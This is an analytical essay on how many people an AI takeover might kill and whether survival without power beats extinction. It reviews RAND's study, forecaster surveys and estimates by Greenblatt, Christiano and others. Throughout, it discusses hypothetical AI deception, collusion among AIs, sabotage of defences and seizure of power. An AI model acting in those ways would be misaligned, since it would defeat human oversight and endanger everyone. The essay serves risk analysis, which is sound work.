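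Before a takeover, rival AIs might protect people. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that billions of highly competent AI agents could exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and some might try to stop any single agent from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to keep such agents on their side, and that the agents could collude and shut humans out. Kraus thinks even imperfect alignment might prevent widespread collusion. If so, having many AIs would make a takeover less likely, though a fight for control could be deadlier.

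### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by the American research organisation RAND in May 2025, examines whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to prove it wrong. They didn't count a global catastrophe that left survivors.

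They considered three possible causes:

| Cause | RAND's finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | People are too numerous and too spread out |
| Pandemic | Possible, and the team couldn't rule it out | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Deliberate climate change | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear | The work would be on a huge scale and would have to stay hidden |

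The nuclear finding holds even if an AI could launch all the warheads in the world, which number more than 12,000. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Vermeer expects that some people would survive the nuclear winter and might rebuild.

According to Vermeer, a pandemic that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, the disease would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million.

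This assumes that the disease reaches everyone. Let $N$ be the world's population, $r$ the share of people the disease reaches, and $d$ the share of those people who die. The number of survivors is

$$S=N(1-rd)$$

If a disease killed everybody it reached but missed one person in a thousand, about 8 million people would survive. That is ten times as many as in Vermeer's example, so a little isolation can save more people than a little resistance to the disease. The RAND team thought close to 100% lethality was probably achievable, but an AI would still have to find another way to kill the people who had cut themselves off.

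The team thought ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. Much stronger, deliberate warming could leave them nowhere to go. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team calling this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team also found it unclear what AI would contribute, since the threat exists without it.

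Looking at each cause separately probably understates the danger. The team accepts that a capable attacker might combine several methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, including a natural one. So extinction could follow even if the first attack left enough people to rebuild.

Vermeer's overall conclusion is that killing everyone would be very hard but not impossible. According to the team, an AI would need all of the following, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

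- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

These requirements are demanding for an AI plotting while people still run the world, but much less so after a takeover. By then the AI would already control the physical systems, and it would hardly matter whether anyone knew its plans. It might still need years to replace the workers who keep it running, but after that, the main requirement left on RAND's list would be the objective. The study is therefore better evidence about what an AI could do while humans still have power than after it becomes dominant.

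### The last survivors

Many forecasters have also concluded that killing everyone would be extremely hard. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. They discussed their forecasts in teams and wrote down their main arguments. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the rules counted any fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction, so the forecasters were estimating the chance of something slightly easier than killing everyone.

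Several teams argued that people in remote places would survive. About two million people live in the Sahara, and one team estimated that about 10,000 people live in uncontacted groups, which need nothing from the rest of the world. Another thought an AI would have no more reason to exterminate people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons, since neither could threaten it. A third team wrote that even a paperclip maximizer would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for people to use as raw material. On this view, an AI would have to make extinction an explicit aim to kill nearly everyone. Forecasters on the other side replied that an advanced AI could develop technologies nobody has thought of yet.

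The forecasts reflect this difficulty. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests, very roughly, that one in six such AI catastrophes would end in extinction. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives figures of 9% and 1% for all causes together, or one in nine. The difference fits Astral Codex Ten's suggestion that participants considered AI the most likely cause of extinction because it can deliberately hunt down survivors, unlike a bomb or a virus.

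I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers. Forecasting ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, and the quality of the discussion varied. One participant remembered a group member who thought humanity could end only if God decided to end it. The argument about remote places is more useful, but it depends on the AI's motive. It gives good reason to think that an AI that only wanted to remove threats would leave some people alone, but not that those people would survive if the AI's industry kept expanding.

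The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). The reply argues that those who seize power seldom do so by killing everyone. By its figures, the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered. That is about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that gained control with similarly few deaths could then kill the survivors by any means, over any length of time.

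An AI in control would have plenty of time to deal with survivors. If 800,000 people survived and their numbers grew by 2% a year, they would need more than 460 years to return to today's population, and the AI could stop them at any point. But the Dutch example also shows that survival depends heavily on what the victor wants. Most people in the Netherlands lived through the occupation, but the occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, whom they had set out to destroy.

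The Observatory also objects that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to the three causes in the study. That is true, but without an example of another cause, it is hard to know how much difference one would make. A reader made the same point in a comment on the post, adding that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools.

### Would a partial extermination be stable?

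RAND and the tournament's forecasters both think killing most people would be much easier than killing everyone. The researcher John Clark Levin thinks a rogue superintelligence would probably either kill relatively few people or leave at most a tiny number of survivors, with anything in between unlikely.

Levin's main analogy is with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and of those that do kill someone, roughly half kill everyone on board, while only a small minority kill something like 35% or 50% of the passengers. A plane can hit the ground at many speeds and angles, but very few combinations produce forces that kill about half the people inside. Levin thinks that, similarly, only a narrow, intermediate range of an AI's possible abilities and intentions would lead it to kill about half of humanity. In many combinations it is too weak or too well disposed to kill many people, and in many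 others it is powerful enough to kill humanity several times over.

He gives two further reasons. The first is that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, so an AI would be unlikely to kill billions of them incidentally while the rest looked on. If they didn't defeat it early, it would probably exterminate them to end the threat. The second is that defences tend to hold until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic down until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. After that, deaths can rise very quickly.

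The analogy is weak because everyone on a plane is in the same crash, while people are spread across a planet, which is why the tournament's forecasters expected survivors. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population, so a disaster can kill a large share of people without killing nearly everyone. Levin could reply that an AI might deliberately kill the survivors, which the plague could not do. His argument is therefore strongest for an AI that sees people as enemies, and weaker for one that has stopped needing them.

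It also doesn't settle whether anyone would be left. Levin puts extinction in the same category as a tiny fraction of humanity being kept alive in zoo-like conditions. An AI strong enough to kill everyone could also safely keep a few thousand captives, so which outcome occurred would again depend on its goals.

Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh gains and losses the way most of this debate assumes. When today's models defy people, he says, they have usually taken on a delusional or openly malicious persona. A future system might do the same and set out to kill everyone, even at great loss and risk to itself. If he is right, it matters less how little an AI would lose by sparing people.

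### Whether defences could keep up

Some scenarios make mass killing look easy. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others (April 2025), has two endings. In one of them, AI has wiped out humanity by 2030. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes this ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), arguing that biological attack, cyberattack and superhuman persuasion are each far from certain to succeed.

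His main objection is that the scenario lets the leading AI become enormously more powerful while everyone else's defences stay much as they are. The technology that strengthens an attacker should also help people detect diseases sooner, clean the air in buildings and fix software flaws. Kraus makes a similar point about the takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which people could have been more careful at almost every obstacle the AI gets past. For example, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could watch more powerful ones for signs of malice.

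The usual reply is that the defences would also come from AI. In *AI 2027*, the best systems are all on the same side by the end. They could choose not to invent a defence that would hinder them, or supply a version that didn't work. Buterin's argument therefore holds only if power is spread among many AIs that aren't all allied against people. Having many AI companies isn't enough, because their systems might still cooperate.

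Defences would make an AI less likely to win, and they could save many lives in the failed takeover attempts that Greenblatt worries about. They would be much less useful after a successful takeover, because the AI would control the factories, hospitals and power supply that the defences need.

### Extinction without a murderous AI

The RAND team concluded that none of its three causes would plausibly lead to extinction unless somebody intended it. That is a conclusion about those causes, and it leaves out industrial expansion. It also doesn't say that the somebody has to be an AI. Critch and Tsimerman classify stories about AI and mass death by whether anyone meant to kill and, if so, who:

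| Who intends to kill | Their example |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines gradually displace farming, and people starve |
| States | Automated armies escalate a border conflict into a world war |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments, and one company starts a pandemic |
| Individuals | People practise atrocities in simulations, and some come to want the real thing |
| AI systems | The AI itself means to kill people |

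The categories cover every possible case, and a story that fits several goes into the first one it fits. Intent to kill some people is enough to make a story intentional, even if nobody wanted the others to die. Critch and Tsimerman compare this to the legal rule that a murderer who kills bystanders by accident is guilty of murdering them too.

Only the last category requires an AI that wants people dead. In the story about states, the drones do what their governments programmed them to do. Leaders who want to look tough write increasingly strict "red lines" into their defence systems. Each small violation then sets off a larger automatic response, and any leader who tries to reverse the process looks weak. The machines can go on fighting even as the people they were defending die out. No AI seizes power in this story, so it belongs to the extinction risk that doesn't depend on a takeover.

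These stories show what could happen but give no probabilities. They also cover cases where "almost all" humans die, so the tournament's argument about remote survivors still applies to some of them. A war between automated armies could end with people still alive on distant islands. Survival is harder in the story where nobody intends harm, because the machines' economy keeps taking land as long as it grows.

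## Estimates of how many people would die if AI took over

Greenblatt has published the most explicit estimate. In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, he guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive in expectation, with about a 25% chance that it would kill everyone. The first figure is an average over all the ways a takeover could go, so it would also be 50% if a takeover were equally likely to kill everyone or no one.

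He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. But he states most of his inputs, so anyone can redo the calculations and see which inputs matter.

### What Greenblatt counts

Greenblatt defines a takeover as rogue AIs seizing effectively all power. He excludes cases where they gain it through deals with humans that the AIs mostly keep, and futures in which digital people hold a good share of the power.

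His broad definition of death includes changing people so drastically without their informed consent that they become very different people, for example by rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI. It also includes uploading people against their will, unless they would be fine with it on reflection. He counts the outcome as extinction if the takeover causes everyone to be dead in this sense within 300 years.

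Unlike the biological definition, Greenblatt's wouldn't count it as extinction if everyone freely chose to become an upload, even though no living humans would remain. He could also call it extinction if an AI rewired everybody, even if they were all still biologically alive. He thinks such rewiring is unlikely, so it probably adds little to his total.

### The sums

Greenblatt considers three causes of death: industrial expansion, hostility and the takeover itself. He works out the first in steps:

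1. There is an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. This can be their own concern or something that outside parties would give them in return.
2. There is a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough. The chance that the motive exists and works is therefore 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%.
3. There is perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. This lowers the chance of failure from 20% to about 15%, so people are protected in 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%, of takeovers.
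4. That leaves 28% in which nothing protects them. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, so he puts the chance that expansion kills a large share of people at 25%.
5. He puts the chance that it kills everyone at 15%.

He gives an 8% chance that hostility causes many deaths and a 4% chance that it causes extinction. Assuming that expansion doesn't kill everyone, he expects 25% of people to die from the takeover itself, with a 5% chance of extinction.

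The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. Adding them counts some cases twice, because two causes could each have been enough. If the causes are independent, the total is

$$1-(0.85\times0.96\times0.95)\approx22\%$$

In the other 75% of takeovers, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die. Expected deaths are then

$$0.25+0.75\times0.35\approx51\%$$

or about four billion people. He doesn't derive the 35%, but his other figures roughly reproduce it. Outside the extinction cases, expansion would kill about 16% of people on average, the takeover itself about 21%, and hostility perhaps 3%. Together, if independent, these come to 36%.

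### Changing one input

One reader of the post accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that AIs would care even "a little bit" at no more than 10–15%. The reader gave about 1% to concern acquired in training, 1% to bargains with humans in other branches of reality, and 5–10% to aliens of some kind. The reader gave training such a low figure because they thought developers who could make an AI value people for their own sake would also have prevented the takeover. If some human-related goal did survive, the reader expected the AI to satisfy it with simulated humans who need few resources and praise the AI all day.

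The effect on the total depends on the last step of Greenblatt's list, from 25% to 15%, which he doesn't explain. He may assume that expansion kills everyone in about 54% of the cases where nothing protects people (15 out of 28). Or he may assume that an AI with no motive to spare people always kills everyone, while an AI whose motive is too weak leaves some survivors. The second reading also gives 15%, and it fits his statement that everyone would die without any such motive.

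The table shows the chance of extinction from all three causes under each assumption, treating the causes as independent.

| Chance of a motive to spare people | Expansion kills everyone in 54% of unprotected cases | An AI without a motive always kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 22% | 22% |
| 50% | 37% | 54% |
| 15% (the reader) | 52% | 86% |
| 10% (the reader) | 54% | 91% |

The last column is probably a little high because it doesn't account for AIs that don't want to expand. Even so, changing one number can bring Greenblatt's estimate close to Yudkowsky and Soares's. The other inputs matter much less. Doubling the chance of extinction through hostility adds about three percentage points, and doubling the chance that a motive fails adds at most six.

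The 50% row is based on Christiano's comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he said he could see putting the chance that an AI would care a bit about people as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

Greenblatt has since become slightly less optimistic. In comments on the copy of his notes on the forum LessWrong, he put the chance that AIs themselves care enough at 35%, and the chance that trade would give them enough reason at 75%, if they care about such trade and nobody pays more for a different outcome. If these were independent, the chance that at least one holds would be 84%, almost exactly his original figure. But he agreed that they are correlated, since both depend on how common kindness is among powerful minds, so the combined figure should be lower.

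He also raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and his estimate of the chance of something "effectively like extinction" to about 25%. If the 25% also covers expansion alone, his total for extinction rises to about 32%. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what to count as extinction.

Another participant thought an AI with a reason to save people would be more likely to store or upload them than to leave them alone. Greenblatt said that counting forced uploads as deaths makes little difference to his estimates.

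### Other people's numbers

Greenblatt's revisions show how unstable such estimates are. In 2023 he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone if that happened. Together these imply a 33% chance of extinction if AI took over. He later lowered the first figure to 20%, which would make extinction about 13% likely if the two-thirds still held.

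Christiano has estimated the chance of mass death, rather than extinction, if AI took over. He wrote in 2023 that billions of deaths in a takeover were "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". In a separate set of guesses that year, he put the chance of a takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%, which again implies a 50% chance of most people dying if AI took over.

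*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists an even broader figure for Christiano, 46%. This is his estimate of the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of building powerful AI, whether or not anybody dies. Takeovers that kill most people account for less than a quarter of that 46%.

Levin's estimate looks far gloomier, with expected deaths of about 89% given a takeover. He reaches it from three outcomes that don't assume a takeover:

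- a 29% chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions
- an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people
- a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%

If half of humanity dies on average in the middle group, the first two outcomes give expected deaths of (29 + 4) ÷ 37, or 89% of humanity. So the figure seems to rest on the assumption that every takeover kills more than 1% of people. If 13 of the 63 percentage points were takeovers with almost no deaths, expected deaths given a takeover would fall to 66%. Much of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt may therefore come from how they define a takeover.

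Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that everyone would die. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yudkowsky's chance of doom as above 95%. MIRI, the research institute where both men work, said in 2024 that only a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development would prevent misaligned AI "from destroying humanity". A MIRI employee defended such language that year, saying they wouldn't feel comfortable with it if they thought there was even a 10% chance that humanity would have a small future in an alien zoo or around a spare star.

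Soares's own comments are less absolute. He said he wasn't arguing with high confidence against a small future of that kind, and that he hadn't thought much about the details. But he also said he saw no plausible future in which humanity avoided something he would count as death, which includes an AI replacing people with an "optimized" imitation of humanity.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) gives a 95% chance that the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. That 95% includes futures in which everyone survives, so it is not an estimate of the chance that people would die. The remaining 5% allows for the possibility that the AIs would create a good future.

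| Estimate | What it assumes | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2023 | Misaligned AI takes over | Deaths, but not brains that an AI preserves and later revives | 33% for extinction |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Misaligned AI seizes effectively all power | Deaths, most forced uploads and drastic rewiring | 25% for extinction, 50% expected deaths |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takes over | Billions of deaths | About 50% |
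| Levin | AI takes over and, apparently, kills more than 1% of people | Deaths | 89% expected deaths |
| Soares | A superhuman AI that nobody has aligned | Deaths, and replacement by an imitation of humanity | Near certainty |
| Carlsmith | Permanent, unintended disempowerment | Loss of the future's value, with or without deaths | 95% |

### Surveys that merge death with loss of power

The best-known survey figure combines extinction with disempowerment, so it can't be used to estimate how many people would die. In 2023, researchers asked AI experts for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A respondent who said 5% might have meant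 5% for extinction, or 1% for extinction and 4% for humanity surviving without power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reported criticism of the question's framing.

Later surveys have also combined extinction and permanent disempowerment in one question. An audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% before the discussion began, though people who attend such events are not typical. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models from 33 developers gave a median answer of 10%. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk answered a similar question about the period before 2100, with a median of 25%. One of them put extinction alone below 10% but called permanent disempowerment a significant possibility.

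The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* avoids the problem by asking about deaths. In 2026 its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast the chance that AI would directly kill more than 10% of the world's population. These forecasts also don't estimate how many people would die if AI took over, because such a catastrophe wouldn't require a takeover and could leave most people alive.

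One small poll, *Quick polls on AGI doom*, did separate mass death from disempowerment without mass death. In December 2025, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum estimated the chance of each if somebody built AGI, an AI about as capable as people across the board. Both medians were 15%. Taken at face value, these figures imply that about half of the bad outcomes would involve mass death, in line with Christiano's view. But only 12 people answered the question about mass death and at most seven answered the one about disempowerment, so this is very weak evidence.

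The poll is more informative about how people use the word "doom". Of the 21 people who chose the mildest outcome they would still call doom, about 80% didn't count disempowerment. One respondent who did count it gave it a 60% chance and gave mass death a much lower one. That person's "p(doom)" is over 60% by their own definition and far lower by the majority's.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

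Nobody can check these estimates against past AI takeovers, because there haven't been any, and if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be alive to confirm it. Axios notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Christiano asks readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and says he might give 33% one day and 66% another.

Carlsmith's figures are also uncertain. He multiplied six probabilities to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for them, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood. He also warns that people are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower the product. Greenblatt's method has the opposite bias, because he adds the probabilities of different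 ways everyone could die, and someone reluctant to put any of them near zero will get a higher total by listing more.

Survey answers can also be inconsistent. In the 2022 edition of the AI researchers' survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%. Respondents who considered only cases where this happened because humans couldn't control AI gave a median of 10%, even though the broader question includes those cases. The language models' answers varied much less than human experts' do, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%, but this agreement doesn't prove they are accurate, because the models have learned from much of the same text.

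Greenblatt doesn't think his estimate should change many decisions. In his view, someone who thinks a takeover has a 10% chance of causing extinction should act much like someone who thinks the chance is 90%, since both have strong reasons to prevent a takeover. One reader doubted that anyone knows enough to justify any number.

The arithmetic still helps show where people disagree. All the estimates of deaths given a takeover are high, so the claim that a takeover would probably leave nearly everyone unharmed has little support among these forecasters. The dispute over whether everyone would die is mostly about Greenblatt's 85%, and a critic who thinks 25% is far too low for extinction can explain why an AI would have no reason at all to keep anyone alive.

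## Whether survival without power is much better than extinction

Soares, Christiano and Greenblatt expect very different numbers of deaths after a takeover, but all three think it would be a disaster whatever the number. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says the exact chance of mass death has little effect on how much he cares about AI risk. He would find a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of billions of deaths unacceptable, and he also wants humanity to build a flourishing civilization, not just survive. Greenblatt endorsed a summary of his view in which a takeover is "obviously really bad and scary" whether or not it kills everyone. Soares cares most about what happens to the universe as a whole, and a dominant AI would decide that even if it kept a few humans alive.

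How much the chance of extinction matters depends on what someone values. Let $L$ be the value they place on people alive today living out their lives, $F$ the value they place on humanity controlling its long-term future, and $q$ the chance that a takeover kills everyone. If people otherwise live out normal lives, the expected loss from a takeover is

$$F+qL$$

The table shows what happens when $q$ rises from 25%, Greenblatt's estimate, to 95%, which is nearer to Soares's view.

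| Size of $F$ | Loss if $q$ is 25% | Loss if $q$ is 95% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 times $L$ | 99.25 $L$ | 99.95 $L$ | 0.7% |
| Equal to $L$ | 1.25 $L$ | 1.95 $L$ | 56% |
| A quarter of $L$ | 0.5 $L$ | 1.2 $L$ | 140% |

Soares's priorities put him near the top row. People who care mainly about family and friends are nearer the bottom, where the extinction figure more than doubles what is at stake. They still have good reason to prevent a takeover with a 25% chance of killing everyone. The figure would change their decision only if preventing the takeover meant giving up something else they value.

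### What people could lose

The philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three kinds of disempowerment:

- domination, where someone has illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise wouldn't
- incapacitation, where people lose the ability to build a good life, from finding food and shelter to forming friendships
- disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilization

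Bales mostly sets aside how bad each of these is, and allows that some cases might even be desirable, such as when a cruel dictator, rather than a democracy, loses control of a society. Having power over people also doesn't always disempower them. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players consent to this and benefit from it.

In a comfortable reserve, people would lose their influence over civilization but could still build good lives. Bales points out that a vastly superior AI would have little to gain from human work and little to fear from human anger, so it might leave people alone. One commenter on Soares's post adds that survivors need not be stuck in the solar system or with primitive technology, because an AI could give them more using very little of its resources. Most individuals would hardly notice the loss of influence, since one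 person among eight billion has almost none to begin with.

The larger problem is that nobody could correct the AI if it changed its mind. People who care about humanity's survival now make many of the decisions that affect it, and Bales notes that disenfranchisement would remove this safeguard. If the AI had a 0.1% chance each year of deciding to stop supporting people, humanity would have about an even chance of surviving 700 years. Humanity also faces risks when it governs itself, but it can try to reduce them.

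An AI could also let everyone live out a natural life but allow no more births. Greenblatt's 2023 estimates did not count this as killing people, although humans would be extinct within little more than a century. It would spare people a violent death, but for anyone who mainly values humanity's future, it would be almost as bad as a massacre. Humanity might also die out without an AI forbidding births. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay about the different outcomes people call doom, suggests that states will stop worrying about falling birth rates once machines are cheaper workers and soldiers than people. It gives South Korea's rate as 0.72 children per woman. At that rate, each generation is about a third the size of the one before, and a population of 8 billion would fall below 5,000 in 14 generations, or roughly 400 years.

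Some forms of survival could be worse than death. Bales suggests that an AI with unlimited ambitions might extract as much work as possible from people and repress even minor interference. Suppose 95% of the futures in which people survive are good for them and 5% are terrible. Survival is then better than extinction on average if a terrible future is less than 19 times as bad as a good one is good. People disagree about whether such a comparison makes sense, and some would not risk endless torture for any amount of happiness.

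### A kind master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if computers ever got control, people would survive "at their sufferance", and with luck might become their pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be slavery even if the owners were kind. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in their choices without having to consider their interests or opinions, even if it never does. On this account, a dog allowed to roam the house is still not free, because its owner could shut the door at any time.

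Sparrow responds to several arguments that such an AI could be compatible with freedom. He compares an AI that interferes only for people's own good to a benevolent dictator, whose subjects are free only if they can resist. An AI that asked people what they want and then carried out their wishes would resemble a good government, but citizens can overthrow a government, whereas a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit its power. Sparrow thinks even a guarantee that the AI would never want to harm people wouldn't be enough, because it could still harm them if it did want to. The AI would have to be incapable of wanting to harm them, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

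He also expects people to pander to the AI and worry about displeasing it, as many women and employees have had to do with men or bosses who had power over them.

This is a good argument that comfort would not make up for everything people had lost, but it doesn't show that they might as well be dead, and Sparrow doesn't claim that it does. Most people who have lived under masters still wanted to live. The argument also applies to an AI that turns out as its developers hoped, so it is a reason not to build a superintelligence at all, which is Sparrow's conclusion. It does little to show how much worse a rogue AI would be. Bales distinguishes an AI that merely could control people from one that does. Anyone who objects only to actual control will rate life under a kind AI much higher than Sparrow does.

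### The case for rule by AI

Some people would welcome a powerful AI ruler if it had good values. *Varieties of Doom* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch*, in which Moloch stands for the competitive pressures that lead people to destroy what they value. Alexander hopes that a single superintelligence on humanity's side could suppress all competition permanently and "kill Moloch dead". On this view, people would give up little control, because competition already prevents them from steering civilization where they want.

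Alexander's hope depends on developers giving the AI good values, so it shows at most that people could flourish under an AI with such values, not under a rogue one. Even a benevolent AI ruler might leave people unhappy. *Varieties of Doom* suggests that if machines were better artists, leaders and friends than humans, people might spend their lives "wallowing in our own inferiority", with no reason to seek out one another's company.

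A different defence is that the AIs matter too. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, thinks AIs that don't share human preferences have moral value comparable to that of humans. He thinks they would probably be conscious, and would have much in common with people because they learn from human data. He is happy for them to have some control over the future, as he would be for human children who didn't share all his values. But he expects AIs to work mostly within existing institutions, as he thinks genetically engineered humans would if they became smarter than everyone else. His optimism therefore applies to sharing power gradually, not to a sudden, irreversible takeover.

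If AIs can have lives worth living, human extinction might not be the worst outcome. *Varieties of Doom* illustrates this with a choice between two buttons:

1. The first has a 15% chance of killing about 95% of people and leaving the rest unable ever to rebuild an industrial civilization. It represents the danger of nuclear war during a 30-year pause in AI development.
2. The second has a 10% chance of killing everyone and replacing them with another intelligent species, which settles the universe and creates a future 70% as valuable as the one humans would have created.

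The essay argues that anyone who judges by consequences should press the second button. But with these numbers, the second button kills fewer people on average (10%, compared with 14%) and puts less of the long-term future at risk even if the successors are worthless. The example therefore tests how much successors matter only if the two risks are equal. With a 10% risk on each, the first button could leave a small human population with no great future, while the second could leave no humans and a future 70% as good. Someone who still prefers the second must think that worthy successors matter more than the survivors.

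Carl Shulman, who also writes on the ethics of AI, gives a reason not to judge only by the total value of the future. He says human morality includes practices that let people with different ideals live alongside one another, and that most forms of utilitarianism leave these out. Anyone who followed such a theory with unlimited power would, he says, ruin nearly everyone now alive. For instance, a utilitarian ruler might take what all living things need to survive and use it to create more happiness elsewhere.

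Yudkowsky and Soares also care about minds other than human ones, but they expect a rushed superintelligence to be a terrible successor. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the supplement to their book, argues that it might not be conscious, and that even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with other minds that flourish. In a parable by Soares, an AI kills all humans and several alien civilizations, then covers galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody is there to watch. The parable is an illustration of their prediction, not evidence for it, but it shows why intelligence alone would not make a successor worthy. If they are right, the universe would be wasted after a takeover whether or not humans survived, so human survival would account for most of the difference between survival without power and extinction.

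### Whether the warning is honest

People who hear warnings about AI may not share the priorities of those who give them. One commenter on Soares's post argued that most people care far more about whether they, their families and their society will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argued that if death is not almost certain, telling people that it is would be deceptive, because it could make them worry more than they otherwise would. The commenter compared this to climate activists claiming that missing the next emissions target would soon kill every human.

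The commenter also thought Soares had a particular duty to examine the claim as critically as he would if it were inconvenient for him. Soares cares most about the distant future, and a prediction that everyone will die helps persuade other people to do what he wants.

Soares replied that this was off topic, and added a sentence at the start of the post to clarify its narrow purpose. He denied misleading anyone, because he expects something he would count as death. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he considered that outcome unlikely. He also saw no need to mention exotic possibilities such as aliens reviving the dead. He pointed out that most people profess belief in an afterlife but still warn their friends about lethal dangers without mentioning it. He also doubted that most people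 would care mainly about themselves and their loved ones if they thought about it carefully.

The commenter accepted this clarification and said that the remaining disagreement was about the facts. Soares's reply answers the charge of deception, because he believes what he says. It is a weaker answer to the charge that he hadn't checked, as he admitted giving these questions limited attention. His later supplement with Yudkowsky also supports the commenter's view of what most people care about, since it says that people commonly just don't want a rogue superintelligence to kill them, their families or their friends.

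Another reader of the thread had thought that researchers put the chance of literal extinction from unaligned AI above 90%, and was surprised by how much they disagreed. This is only one person's misunderstanding, but it is the kind the commenter was worried about. A warning that doesn't rely on extinction can avoid it. Rendall and colleagues, for example, treat losing control of humanity's future as a danger in its own right, so their case against a race to build superintelligence would hold even if a takeover left most people alive.

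### Decisions that depend on the answer

One such decision is whether to make a deal with a rogue AI. Suppose it offers to spare people if they stop resisting. Let extinction be worth 0, keeping control be worth 1, and survival without power be worth $s$. People win with probability $w$ if they fight and all die if they lose. If they surrender, the AI keeps its promise with probability $r$ and otherwise kills them. Fighting is better if

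$$w>rs$$

If the AI is as likely to keep its promise as to break it, someone who sets $s$ at 0.9 should surrender unless the chance of winning is above 45%, while someone who sets $s$ at 0.01 should fight even with a 1% chance. A population known to set $s$ as high as 0.9 would also be easier to threaten, so willingness to surrender could make a takeover more likely.

People might give up power through what looks like ordinary business. Bales points out that an AI may find trade safer than force, and a series of profitable deals could gradually transfer power to it. Whether people should stop making such deals before they lose power depends on how much they would mind losing it.

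The answer also affects how long people should be willing to wait for advanced AI. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly 1.8 billion would die during a 30-year pause, equal to 22.5% of everyone alive today. Suppose, very generously to the case for speed, that a safe superintelligence would end nearly all deaths at once, and that the pause would eliminate the risk of a takeover. Someone who cared only about the number of present people who die would then prefer to build immediately if

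$$P(T)\times d<22.5\%$$

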